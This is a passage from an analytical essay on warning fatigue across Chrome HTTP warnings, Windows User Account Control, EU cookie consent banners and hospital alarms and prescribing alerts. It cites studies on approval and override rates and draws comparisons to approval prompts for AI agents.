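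A decade earlier, warning users before they opened unencrypted sites would have interrupted them far too often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted connections made up roughly 30% to 45% of Chrome's page visits in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020. Even the remaining few per cent could have produced frequent interruptions, so Google limited the warnings in two ways. Chrome doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because only an attacker on the same local network could exploit them. It also remembers the user's permission for each site. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that Chrome asks again only if the user has stayed away from the site for at least two weeks. Before the change, Google also asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic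 to switch to encrypted connections.

In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. In Google's data from the rollout, quoted by Help Net Security, nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. The warnings are even rarer on phones.

Because Chrome remembers a user's permission to open an HTTP site, it will not warn again if an attacker starts tampering with a site the user visits every day. The new warning is always correct that the connection lacks encryption, but an attacker will seldom be present, so for most users it will be a nuisance alarm. Google has reduced how often people have to answer the warning, but a user who does see one has little more reason than before to think that page is under attack. The trial and rollout figures count warnings but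 don't include a click-through rate, so they don't show whether people heed a warning more when they see it less than once a week.

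## Windows User Account Control before and after its redesign

Windows Vista, released in 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asks for consent before a program makes changes that affect the whole computer, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. Microsoft wanted the prompts to keep users informed and to push other companies to rewrite software that required more rights than it needed.

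### How the prompts worked

An administrator account on Windows can change almost anything on the computer, while a standard account can change little beyond its owner's files and settings. Before Vista, most people used an administrator account for everything. Chen, Dunagan and colleagues point out in *A Black Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least Privilege Incompatibilities* that an attacker who took over any one program therefore controlled the whole system.

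Vista gave administrators two security tokens when they logged in. A token is a record of an account's rights, which Windows checks when a program tries to do something. Programs normally ran with the token that carried only standard rights. Windows used the other token, which carried full administrator rights, only when a program needed it and the user agreed.

According to Ben Fathi's *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's "Engineering Windows 7" blog, Windows then dimmed the screen and showed the prompt on a "secure desktop". Ordinary programs cannot draw on this separate display, so malicious software could not imitate or alter the prompt. An administrator only had to click to approve, but someone with a standard account needed an administrator's password. This let a parent decide what a child installed.

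The approval gave administrator rights to the program, not permission for one particular change. It was therefore broader than an agent's per-action approval.

### Pressure on software makers

Because nearly everyone had been an administrator, developers had written programs that required administrator rights, often by accident. Some programs saved a user's preferences in a part of the system shared by all accounts. Windows had similar faults, and on Windows XP people needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone in the clock's control panel. Vista separated the time zone from the clock, so a travelling employee with a standard account could change the time zone but not the clock.

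Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes UAC as the company's second attempt to get more people to run as standard users. The first attempt, in Windows NT 3.1, made limited accounts available, but they were often painful to use or useless.

In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote that the prompt's main purpose in this plan was convenience, not security. If people had to switch to an administrator account to install something, he argued, most would never switch back, and developers would keep assuming administrator rights. The prompt let people do most of their work with standard rights and grant more when a program needed them. Vista also redirected some misplaced settings to a private copy for each user, which let many old programs run without changes. A program that still asked for administrator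 rights triggered a prompt every time it started, which annoyed the developer's customers.

Users asked Microsoft to let them exempt programs they trusted. Russinovich accepted that the prompts were aggravating, but refused because exemptions would give developers less reason to fix their code. Even if only administrators could edit the list of exempt programs, an installer that the user approved once could add its own program. Agent products, however, often offer standing allow-rules, and Windows now has a time-limited version for AI agents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Windows 11 26H2*, a user's consent to an agent's use of a capability lasts 30 days by default, and administrators can set any period from an hour to a year.

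### Microsoft's figures for Vista

In Vista's first months, people saw at least one UAC prompt in 50% of sessions, where a session lasted from logon to logoff or 24 hours, whichever was shorter. With Vista's first service pack (SP1), a large update, the figure was 33%. Over roughly the same period, the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149.

OSnews' *Rethinking User Account Control* treated the second fall as the cause of the first and concluded that UAC was working. Fathi also credits software makers with much of the improvement, but he adds that prompts become rarer as a computer ages because people install more software and change more settings when it is new. He also credits SP1, which removed some of Windows' own prompts, including some that appeared when people copied files.

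Fathi doesn't say how much each cause contributed, and his figures aren't enough to estimate it reliably. A count of distinct programs depends on how many computers it covers and for how long, and he doesn't say whether these were the same for both counts. Many of the programs that stopped causing prompts may also have had few users, which would help explain why the share of sessions with a prompt fell much less than the number of programs.

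The best sign that other companies changed their programs to prompt less is the shift in the 50 most frequent sources of prompts. Other companies' programs fell from 33 of the 50 in the original Vista to 21 in SP1, while Windows components rose from 17 to 29. Fathi attributes this to outside developers reducing their prompts. Windows still produced about 40% of all prompts, despite Microsoft's own efforts to reduce them.

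### How users answered

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% in SP1, close to the 93% that Anthropic later reported for Claude Code. Fathi wrote that Microsoft was concerned that users were "responding out of habit due to the large number of prompts". As with agents, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were approving out of habit, because most prompts probably followed something the user had chosen to do. Fathi quotes feedback from one user who complained of constantly having to confirm instructions they had just given.

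A laboratory study gave stronger evidence that people weren't taking in the prompts. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one at all.

In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) conducted a user study and interviews to find out what users understood. All the participants used administrator accounts, and most didn't know the risks of doing so or the benefits of a limited account. Most also failed to use UAC as Microsoft intended. Someone who doesn't know what administrator rights allow can read a prompt in full and still have no basis for refusing it.

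The prompts still put pressure on developers. Even users who approved a prompt without reading it could be annoyed enough with the program that caused it to complain or choose another product.

The prompts may not have caused all of the repairs, though. Vista ran programs with standard rights by default, so a program that assumed administrator rights could fail outright, which gave its developer a reason to fix it even if no prompt appeared. Businesses that gave employees standard accounts also wanted these programs fixed. Microsoft had no comparison group of developers whose programs faced the new limits but caused no prompts. UAC as a whole very probably changed how companies wrote software, but how much of that change came from the prompts is unknown.

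### The Windows 7 redesign

Windows 7, released in 2009, replaced what had in effect been an on-off choice with a slider. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes its four positions:

| Setting | Programs from outside Windows | Changes to Windows settings | Screen dims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify (as in Vista) | Prompt | Prompt | Yes |
| Notify only when programs make changes (default) | Prompt | No prompt | Yes |
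| The same, without the secure desktop | Prompt | No prompt | No |
| Never notify | No prompt | No prompt | – |

The two middle settings relied on automatic elevation, in which Windows gives some of its own components administrator rights without asking. To qualify, a component had to carry the digital signature used for code included with Windows and be in a folder that standard users can't modify. Most ordinary programs among these components also needed a marker in their files requesting automatic elevation. Microsoft excluded the command prompt because other developers could have used it to run their scripts with administrator rights instead of fixing their software.

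Microsoft also removed the need for administrator rights from more tasks, such as refreshing a computer's network address or viewing the firewall settings. It combined some duplicate prompts and redesigned the dialog. In a usability test of the new designs, 83% of participants could explain specifically why they were seeing the prompt, compared with 13% in the earlier study. Fathi doesn't say whether the two studies used comparable people and tasks.

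Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported an executive's prediction that users would see far fewer prompts. Windows itself had produced about 40% of Vista's prompts, so automatic elevation could account for a 29% drop even if no other company fixed its software.

Microsoft also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of automatic elevation. *Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) describes two groups using the same early build of Windows 7, one with the new default setting and the other with "Always notify". People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 1 session in 24 under the new default and 1 in 6.7 under "Always notify". Because both groups used the same build, the 72% lower rate under the new default probably came mostly from the setting and not from software fixes.

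DeVaan reports no meaningful difference between the groups in how often Microsoft's security software removed malware. That suggests the extra prompts about Windows settings did little to prevent infections, but he doesn't give the group sizes, and a small test could easily miss a difference in something so rare. Both groups saw prompts for outside programs, so the result doesn't show whether those prompts helped. DeVaan argues that fewer prompts would help people avoid the reflex to "answer yes", but neither he nor Russinovich reports an approval rate for Windows 7.

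Automatic elevation also freed Microsoft from the pressure it had put on outside developers to change their programs. Russinovich defended this by arguing that prompts didn't encourage Microsoft to fix Windows, which it already had good reason to do. But an outside developer could get rid of a prompt only by changing the program, while Microsoft could exempt its own components. A company that makes both an agent and its harness is in Microsoft's position. If customers complain about approval prompts, it can make the agent take fewer risky actions, or leave the agent unchanged and have the harness ask less often.

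### The security objections

In early 2009, critics of the Windows 7 test version found that a program could turn UAC off without the user's consent. The new default did not prompt for changes to Windows settings, and the UAC slider was one of those settings. A malicious script could imitate the user's keystrokes, move the slider to the bottom and then act with full rights.

DeVaan replied that this wasn't a vulnerability, because the script had to be running on the computer already and the demonstrations didn't show how it could get there without consent. Most of the critics who commented on his post accepted the new default and wanted only one extra prompt, to confirm changes to the UAC setting. One compared automatic elevation to letting a child's friend take a drink from the fridge, and said changing the UAC setting was more like removing the lock from a bedroom door.

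Microsoft soon relented and, in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, promised to protect the settings window from simulated keystrokes and to require confirmation for any change to the UAC level. It compared the setting to a password, which people can change only by entering the old one. The blog istartedsomething, which had publicised the flaw, thanked supporters in *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009) but advised anyone using the test version to choose the highest setting until the fix arrived.

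Even after the repair, a malicious program with standard rights could still insert its own code into Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders, and use Explorer's access to automatic elevation to gain administrator rights. Russinovich conceded this, but argued that "Always notify" was no safer because malware could also exploit a prompt the user approved. For example, it could wait for someone to run an installer called Setup.exe and replace the file. If the original had no digital signature, the prompt would show the same name for both.

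His examples show that malware could get past both settings, but not that it could do so equally easily. Under "Always notify", malware still needed a click from the user, whereas automatic elevation could give it administrator rights silently. But when users approve nine prompts in ten, requiring a click may not stop much malware.

Russinovich notes that malware can also steal or delete all of a user's data with only standard rights. A badly chosen agent command can do similar harm. Deleting the contents of a home folder usually requires only its owner's rights, so a prompt like UAC's would not normally appear.

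### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Microsoft has since built a successor, Administrator protection, that drops automatic elevation. Users must authorise every administrative operation, including those by Windows components, and verify their identity through Windows Hello with a face, fingerprint or PIN.

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) explains that approved programs now run under a hidden account with a separate profile. Under the old design, an approved program shared many settings with the user's ordinary programs, and malware could take control of it by altering those settings. Windows also creates an administrator token for each approved program and destroys it when the program ends. However, Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* notes that the feature isn't classed as a formal security boundary.

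Microsoft has been slow to release Administrator Protection. It announced the feature for business customers in November 2024 and later extended it to consumers, according to Thurrott's *Administrator Protection is Coming Soon to Windows 11*. The feature was not included in the 2025 edition of Windows 11, as Neowin reported in *Microsoft delays an important Windows 11 25H2 feature for office PCs*, and began to reach users gradually with an optional update in August 2026.

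The 2026 edition, version 26H2, includes it but leaves it off by default. Businesses can turn it on centrally, while Microsoft is still testing the switch for other customers, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026). In October, Microsoft acknowledged that some remote connections could fail on computers that had both the feature and that month's update. It suggested temporarily turning the feature off, according to ITHome's *微软承认部分 Win11 设备不兼容 10 月更新，导致远程桌面连接故障*.

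Microsoft says some programs will need changes to work with the new design, so developers remain under pressure. It doesn't estimate how often users will see a prompt. The closest evidence is DeVaan's test, in which people who had to approve changes to Windows settings were nearly four times as likely to have an irritating session. The increase may be smaller now if fewer everyday tasks need administrator rights.

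Each approval also takes more effort than a click. The identity check should stop someone else at an unlocked computer from approving a change, but it doesn't make the owner read the prompt. The retyping dialog that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested made people process the words that mattered, whereas scanning a fingerprint is the same action whatever the program is about to do.

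## Cookie banners and consent fatigue in European law

Microsoft could redesign its prompts or drop some of them, but cookie banners are harder to remove because they exist to comply with European law. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies remember a shopping basket or keep a user logged in, while others let advertisers recognise the same person across many sites. Banners ask permission for this kind of tracking.

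### A right to choose and the prompt it produced

The consent requirement behind cookie banners comes from Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law. Since a 2009 amendment, websites have needed a person's consent before storing or reading information on their device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) traces the amendment to copyright owners who had secretly installed anti-piracy software on people's computers.

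The directive takes its definition of consent from data protection law, and in May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made that definition stricter. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it through a clear action. An organisation that relies on consent must also be able to prove that it was given. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent under either the GDPR or the older law.

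Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports that, according to Austria's data protection authority, a site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't need a banner. But most sites carried advertising or analytics tools from other companies, and consent has to cover specific purposes and named organisations, so each site asks for its own consent.

Stricter consent rules in Europe led more websites to ask for consent. Degeling and colleagues found that the share of popular European websites with a consent notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% after the GDPR took effect. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined 11,819 European sites for their use of consent management platforms, companies that supply ready-made banners and record the answers. The share of sites using one rose from about 5% before the GDPR to 42% in late 2023. In Germany, it rose from about 10%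 to 35% in the second half of 2020, after a federal court required explicit consent.

The banners may have put some pressure on site owners, as UAC did on software makers. The share of sites with neither a consent platform nor a likely tracker grew from 20% in 2019 to 35% in 2023. The paper suggests that the owners of some smaller sites decided trackers weren't worth the trouble, but also notes that some large sites had built their own banners, which its method couldn't detect.

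### Position, defaults and a missing button

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. The researchers showed each of 82,890 visitors one of several notices in rotation and logged what the visitor did.

The first experiment varied the position of a notice with equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons. 37.1% of visitors responded to the notice when it was in the bottom-left corner, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar along the top of the page, a common position at the time. Utz and colleagues think the corner notice did better because it covered text that people wanted to read.

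The second experiment varied the options and their presentation. Where the only button was "Accept", highlighting it raised the share of phone users who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8%. Ticking the boxes by default had a far larger effect. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with every box ticked, and others saw the same list with every optional box empty. The table shows how many accepted everything, among those who either accepted or refused everything. The last column comes from Cookiebot, a banner supplier that gave the researchers 3 million records from 2,000 other sites.

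| Boxes at the start | German site | Cookiebot's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| Ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

Cookiebot's customers chose their own designs, so those two groups of sites may differ in other ways. On the German site the visitors were comparable, and most submitted whatever the notice already showed, so neither 0.16% nor 83.55% measures how many people wanted tracking. The third experiment varied the wording and included or left out a link to the privacy policy. These changes made little difference.

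In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues collected the designs of 680 cookie banners from the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK, all built with one of five leading consent platforms. They checked for three minimum conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was already ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "Reject all" button, and about a third treated behavior such as scrolling or merely visiting the site as consent.

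They then asked 40 people to install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the pages they visited. Each person answered 32 pop-ups in eight designs over days or weeks. Moving the "Reject all" button off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page made no difference to acceptance, but people ignored non-blocking pop-ups 106 times and blocking ones 28 times.

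The study had few participants. Most were young and educated, and all lived in the United States, where such pop-ups were less familiar. Even so, the result for the missing button is fairly reliable, because each person saw both versions and the estimated effect is large compared with its margin of error (15 to 29 points for the blocking design). Participants could still refuse on a second page, but 93% of interactions ended on the first page.

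### How often people accept, refuse or ignore

*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* also analyses about 25 million answers that one supplier, illow.io, logged on more than 6,000 sites between July 2022 and August 2023. The supplier changed its European banner several times during that period, and the refusal rate changed with it.

| Banner design | Share of answers refusing all optional cookies |
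|---|---|
| Refusal takes several clicks | Under 10% |
| "Reject all" button added | About 20% |
| Closing the banner counts as refusal; banner blocks a blurred page | Over 70% |
| Blurring removed, banner moved to the bottom | 55% |

The third design changed several features at once, so the data can't show how much each contributed. The paper concludes that people mainly wanted the banner gone and used the quickest way to remove it.

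The later fall to 55% may not mean that visitors became more willing to accept cookies. The supplier logged an answer only when a visitor gave one. Suppose 100 people face the blocking banner, and 30 accept while 70 close it or refuse. If the banner no longer blocks the page and 33 of those 70 now ignore it, the log contains 30 acceptances and 37 refusals. The refusal rate has fallen from 70% to 55%, though nobody has changed their mind about cookies. Approval prompts that stop an agent don't leave this particular gap in the data, because the agent waits until someone answers.

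People's survey answers about cookie banners can differ a good deal from their logged choices. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 24% said they accepted all cookies, 21% rejected all and 33% customised their choice. In illow.io's records, only 8,297 answers, about 1 in 3,000, accepted some optional cookies and refused others. The two measures don't match exactly, since the log counts someone who opens the settings and unticks everything as refusing, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In another survey, for *Invisible, Unreadable, and Inaudible Cookie Notices* (2023), 20% of participants said they agreed to notices when they wanted to do something else.

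### Fatigue or manipulation

Designers of security warnings usually want people to heed them, but the owner of a site that earns money from targeted advertising chooses its consent banner and wants visitors to click "Accept". Designs that steer people into decisions against their own interests are called dark patterns. In *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues examined 300 consent notices on news sites by hand. According to the summary in *Cookiescanner* (2023), 43% of the notices made it needlessly difficult to protect one's privacy, and 45.3% highlighted or hid particular options.

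A high acceptance rate is therefore ambiguous. In 2018 Quantcast, one of the largest suppliers of consent platforms, announced that more than 90% of users had consented, which is close to the approval rates for Windows prompts and Claude Code. Those users may have been content with tracking, tired of banners, or unable to find how to refuse.

The experiments help separate the last two explanations. Tired people choose the quickest option, and the designer decides what that option does. When closing the banner counted as refusal, most answers in Europe became refusals, so fatigue alone can't explain why people accept. But steering by design works so well only because many people won't spend a few seconds working against it. Of 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked, 44 said the notice annoyed them and 13 mentioned habit. The survey reached very few visitors, and those who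 answered may not be typical. A mistaken belief also played a part, as 28 of 94 respondents thought they would lose access to the site if they declined.

None of these studies shows that people pay less attention with each additional banner. Utz and colleagues showed each visitor one notice, and illow.io's records don't track individuals from one site to the next. Nouwens and colleagues varied the order of their designs so that repetition wouldn't distort the comparison. A direct test of consent fatigue would show people the same banner and vary how many banners they had already seen.

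The same ambiguity could arise with agents. An agent's developer doesn't earn advertising money from each approval, but users may prefer a product that stops less often. If "Allow" is a bright button and refusing means opening a menu, the approval rate will probably rise, whether or not users are tired.

### Equal buttons and fewer banners

Regulators first tackled the layout of cookie banners. In January 2022 the French data protection authority fined Google and Facebook over their cookie notices. It fined Google €150 million for hiding the option to refuse behind the first page. Later that year illow.io added its "Reject all" button in response. Sites still steer users in subtler ways. *Senseful Consense* cites an analysis of Germany's 500 most popular sites, in which 86% of the banners with a refusal option used visual cues to favour acceptance.

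Making the buttons equal doesn't reduce the number of banners. The European Commission addressed that in its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025. As Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* explains, the Commission published it alongside a separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in June 2026. The cookie proposal had four main parts:

- People could refuse with one click.
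- After a refusal, a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months.
- More uses, such as measuring a site's total audience, would need no consent.
- Sites would have to respect a preference sent automatically by a browser, operating system or other software, much as an agent's user can set standing rules in advance. News media would be exempt.

By June 2026, according to Agence Europe, thirteen member states wanted to deal with cookies outside the package. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council had dropped the browser signal but kept additional exemptions. Kosmo reports that the Council's text also keeps one-click refusal and shortens to four months the time a site must wait before asking again.

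None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations with the Council can begin. Its members had tabled 1,840 amendments by August, and the lead negotiators were aiming for a committee vote before February 2027, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*.

The dispute over the browser signal is partly about money. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, attributes governments' opposition to fear that news publishers would lose advertising income, a fear he says Google encouraged. In response, he cites the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells sites not to sell or share a user's data. Twelve American states require sites to honour it, and he points out that online advertising has not collapsed. Kollnig has worked on this kind of technology. The American signal covers only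 the sale and sharing of data, so its record doesn't establish how a broader European signal would affect publishers' income.

Supporters have a stronger case that such a signal must be binding. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* reports that browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years ago and that the advertising industry ignored it.

Some critics care more about consent than revenue. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* describes a concern that one setting for the whole web might steer people towards allowing all cookies, although the GDPR requires consent to particular uses. The Commission's supporters reply that its proposal was meant to let people manage consent for each site. That would make consent more specific but give people more settings to manage. If browser users behave like the visitors to the German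 shopping site, many will keep the default settings the browser's maker has chosen.

### What a recorded click proves

Because an organisation must be able to prove consent, consent platforms store visitors' answers and pass them on to advertising companies. The three conditions that Nouwens and colleagues tested all concern the banner, which a regulator can inspect. A site can meet all three and still collect clicks from people who only wanted to read the page. Uninformed consent isn't valid under the GDPR, but a regulator can't tell from a stored "yes" whether the person understood the question.

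Few people could have fully understood what they were agreeing to. Half of the UK sites that listed the organisations receiving data named 315 or more. Where a site described them, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, about half an hour's reading. Visitors to the German site typically answered the simpler notices in four or five seconds.

The same click can also mean different things under different laws. On illow.io's banners, closing the window counted as refusal in Europe and as acceptance in California. Matte, Bielova and Santos, cited by Nouwens and colleagues, found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had made a choice.

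An agent's approval log can mislead in the same way. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log may show that an employee clicked "Allow", and the employer or the agent's maker may treat that as proof that the employee authorised the deletion. The entry doesn't show whether the employee read the prompt or whether the prompt made the deletion clear. A company that can use such records to shift blame has a reason to keep showing prompts that prevent little harm.

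## Hospital alarms and prescribing alerts: counts and trials

Reviewers can use a patient's medical record to judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss a safety alert, even though the alert log records little more than a click. Researchers could rarely make the same judgment about dismissed browser warnings or cookie banners.

Bedside monitors in hospitals sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit, or when the heart's rhythm changes, and a nurse then has to come and look. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor who is ordering a drug, for example when the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The doctor can usually override the alert and continue, which makes it a closer parallel to an approval prompt than a monitor alarm is.

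### Counting bedside alarms

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of all alarms in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms amounted to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

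Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. Ordinary movements such as brushing teeth could produce a signal that looked like a dangerous rhythm.

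These checks covered only about 3% of the audible alarms, and one patient produced 45% of the alarms checked. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal at some electrodes, so the software missed some beats. Even if all 5,725 of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were false too.

Many true alarms also needed no treatment. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, only one of whom survived to leave the hospital. About 1 in 320 of the 3,861 alarms therefore signalled an emergency.

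Some of the noise came from settings that didn't suit the patient. One person with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the hospital's limit of 130 beats a minute. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message. Both settings were the manufacturer's defaults, but the hospital had chosen stricter ones. The heart-rate and irregular-rhythm alarms sounded more than 30,000 times for this patient, about 8% of all audible alarms in the five units.

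Boston Medical Center reduced its audible alarms by changing alarm limits and default settings. This doesn't require nurses to become more attentive, but a looser limit can delay the alarm for a patient who is getting worse.

### How quickly nurses respond

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They classed an alarm as valid if it described the patient's condition correctly, and as actionable if it also called for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. Better sensors would therefore remove many of the ward's alarms but leave most of those in intensive care, which were accurate but required no action.

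The researchers timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer if the same patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The analysis compared responses by the same nurse, so the result doesn't simply reflect slower nurses having patients with more alarms.

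Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain this, but their sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse may also have learned, correctly, that a particular child's alarms rarely signaled a real problem. The text message to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so it gave the nurse no reason to treat the next alarm differently.

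Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the median response time was 10.4 minutes. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists several circumstances in which nurses responded faster, including when the alarm signalled a lethal rhythm or the patient had already needed help after an earlier alarm. Nurses evidently used such clues to respond quickly to important alarms while leaving most others for a while.

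Nurses also responded faster early in a shift and when they had less than a year's experience. Years of false alarms may have slowed the more experienced nurses, or newer nurses may have been less confident about judging which alarms could wait.

### Deaths linked to alarms

A patient died at a prominent American hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. That is plausible, although staff who were out of earshot wouldn't have remembered the alarms either. Drew and colleagues describe how press coverage in 2010 brought attention to the problem.

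The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a national alert three years later. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) counted 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries in the commission's database. A Food and Drug Administration database held more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. The two counts shouldn't be added, because the same death could appear in both. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, notes that the Joint Commission's figures cover January 2009 to June 2012 and that hospitals are known to under-report such events.

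Not all of these deaths resulted from fatigue. The Joint Commission identified alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but its *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also lists devices that sound alike and default settings that nobody has changed. Like other accident reports, these counts show that missed alarms can kill, but they don't show how often that happens.

### How often doctors override prescribing alerts

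Doctors override most prescribing alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An influential earlier review found almost the same range, 49% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

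An override means only that the doctor kept the order. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. These overrides make the alert look less effective, even though the doctors said they would follow its advice. But some doctors may have picked these reasons because that was the quickest way past the alert.

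Doctors also draw on what they know about the patient. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that the odds of accepting a drug interaction alert were about one thirtieth as high if the patient had received the drug before. If a patient has already tolerated a drug, the doctor has evidence that a general rule about drug pairs doesn't include.

### Judging overrides case by case

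Many of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review had pharmacists or doctors judge whether each override was appropriate. They compared the prescriber's reason with the patient's chart and with published guidelines. The results varied widely:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
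| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older people | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Clinicians have the best case for overriding allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug without a reaction or the allergy record was wrong. For drug interaction alerts, the alert type is a poor predictor of whether an override was justified. Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate in a study of outpatient care and 62% in a study at a teaching hospital. Reviewers used different criteria in different studies, so some of the variation may come from how strictly they judged.

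*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant to the patient. If those alerts had interrupted prescribing, a doctor who overrode ten out of eleven could have been right every time. An override rate near 90% is compatible with careful prescribing, just as a perfect reviewer of an agent's actions would approve nearly all of them.

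Even a small share of wrong overrides can amount to many errors. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. If that rate applied to every override, about 1,080 would have needed a change. Prescribers accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations, which suggests that many of the overrides in question were oversights rather than firm decisions.

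About half of that hospital's alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and did not account for details such as a patient's heart-test results. Refining a few rules could therefore spare doctors many interruptions.

Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Even a low rate of inappropriate overrides is a concern if the resulting errors are serious.

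### Repeated reminders and fatigue

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether high override rates come from overload or from desensitization, a habituation-like decline in response to a particular alert over time.

One study followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City for three and a half years. Their software showed about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had almost no room to fall.

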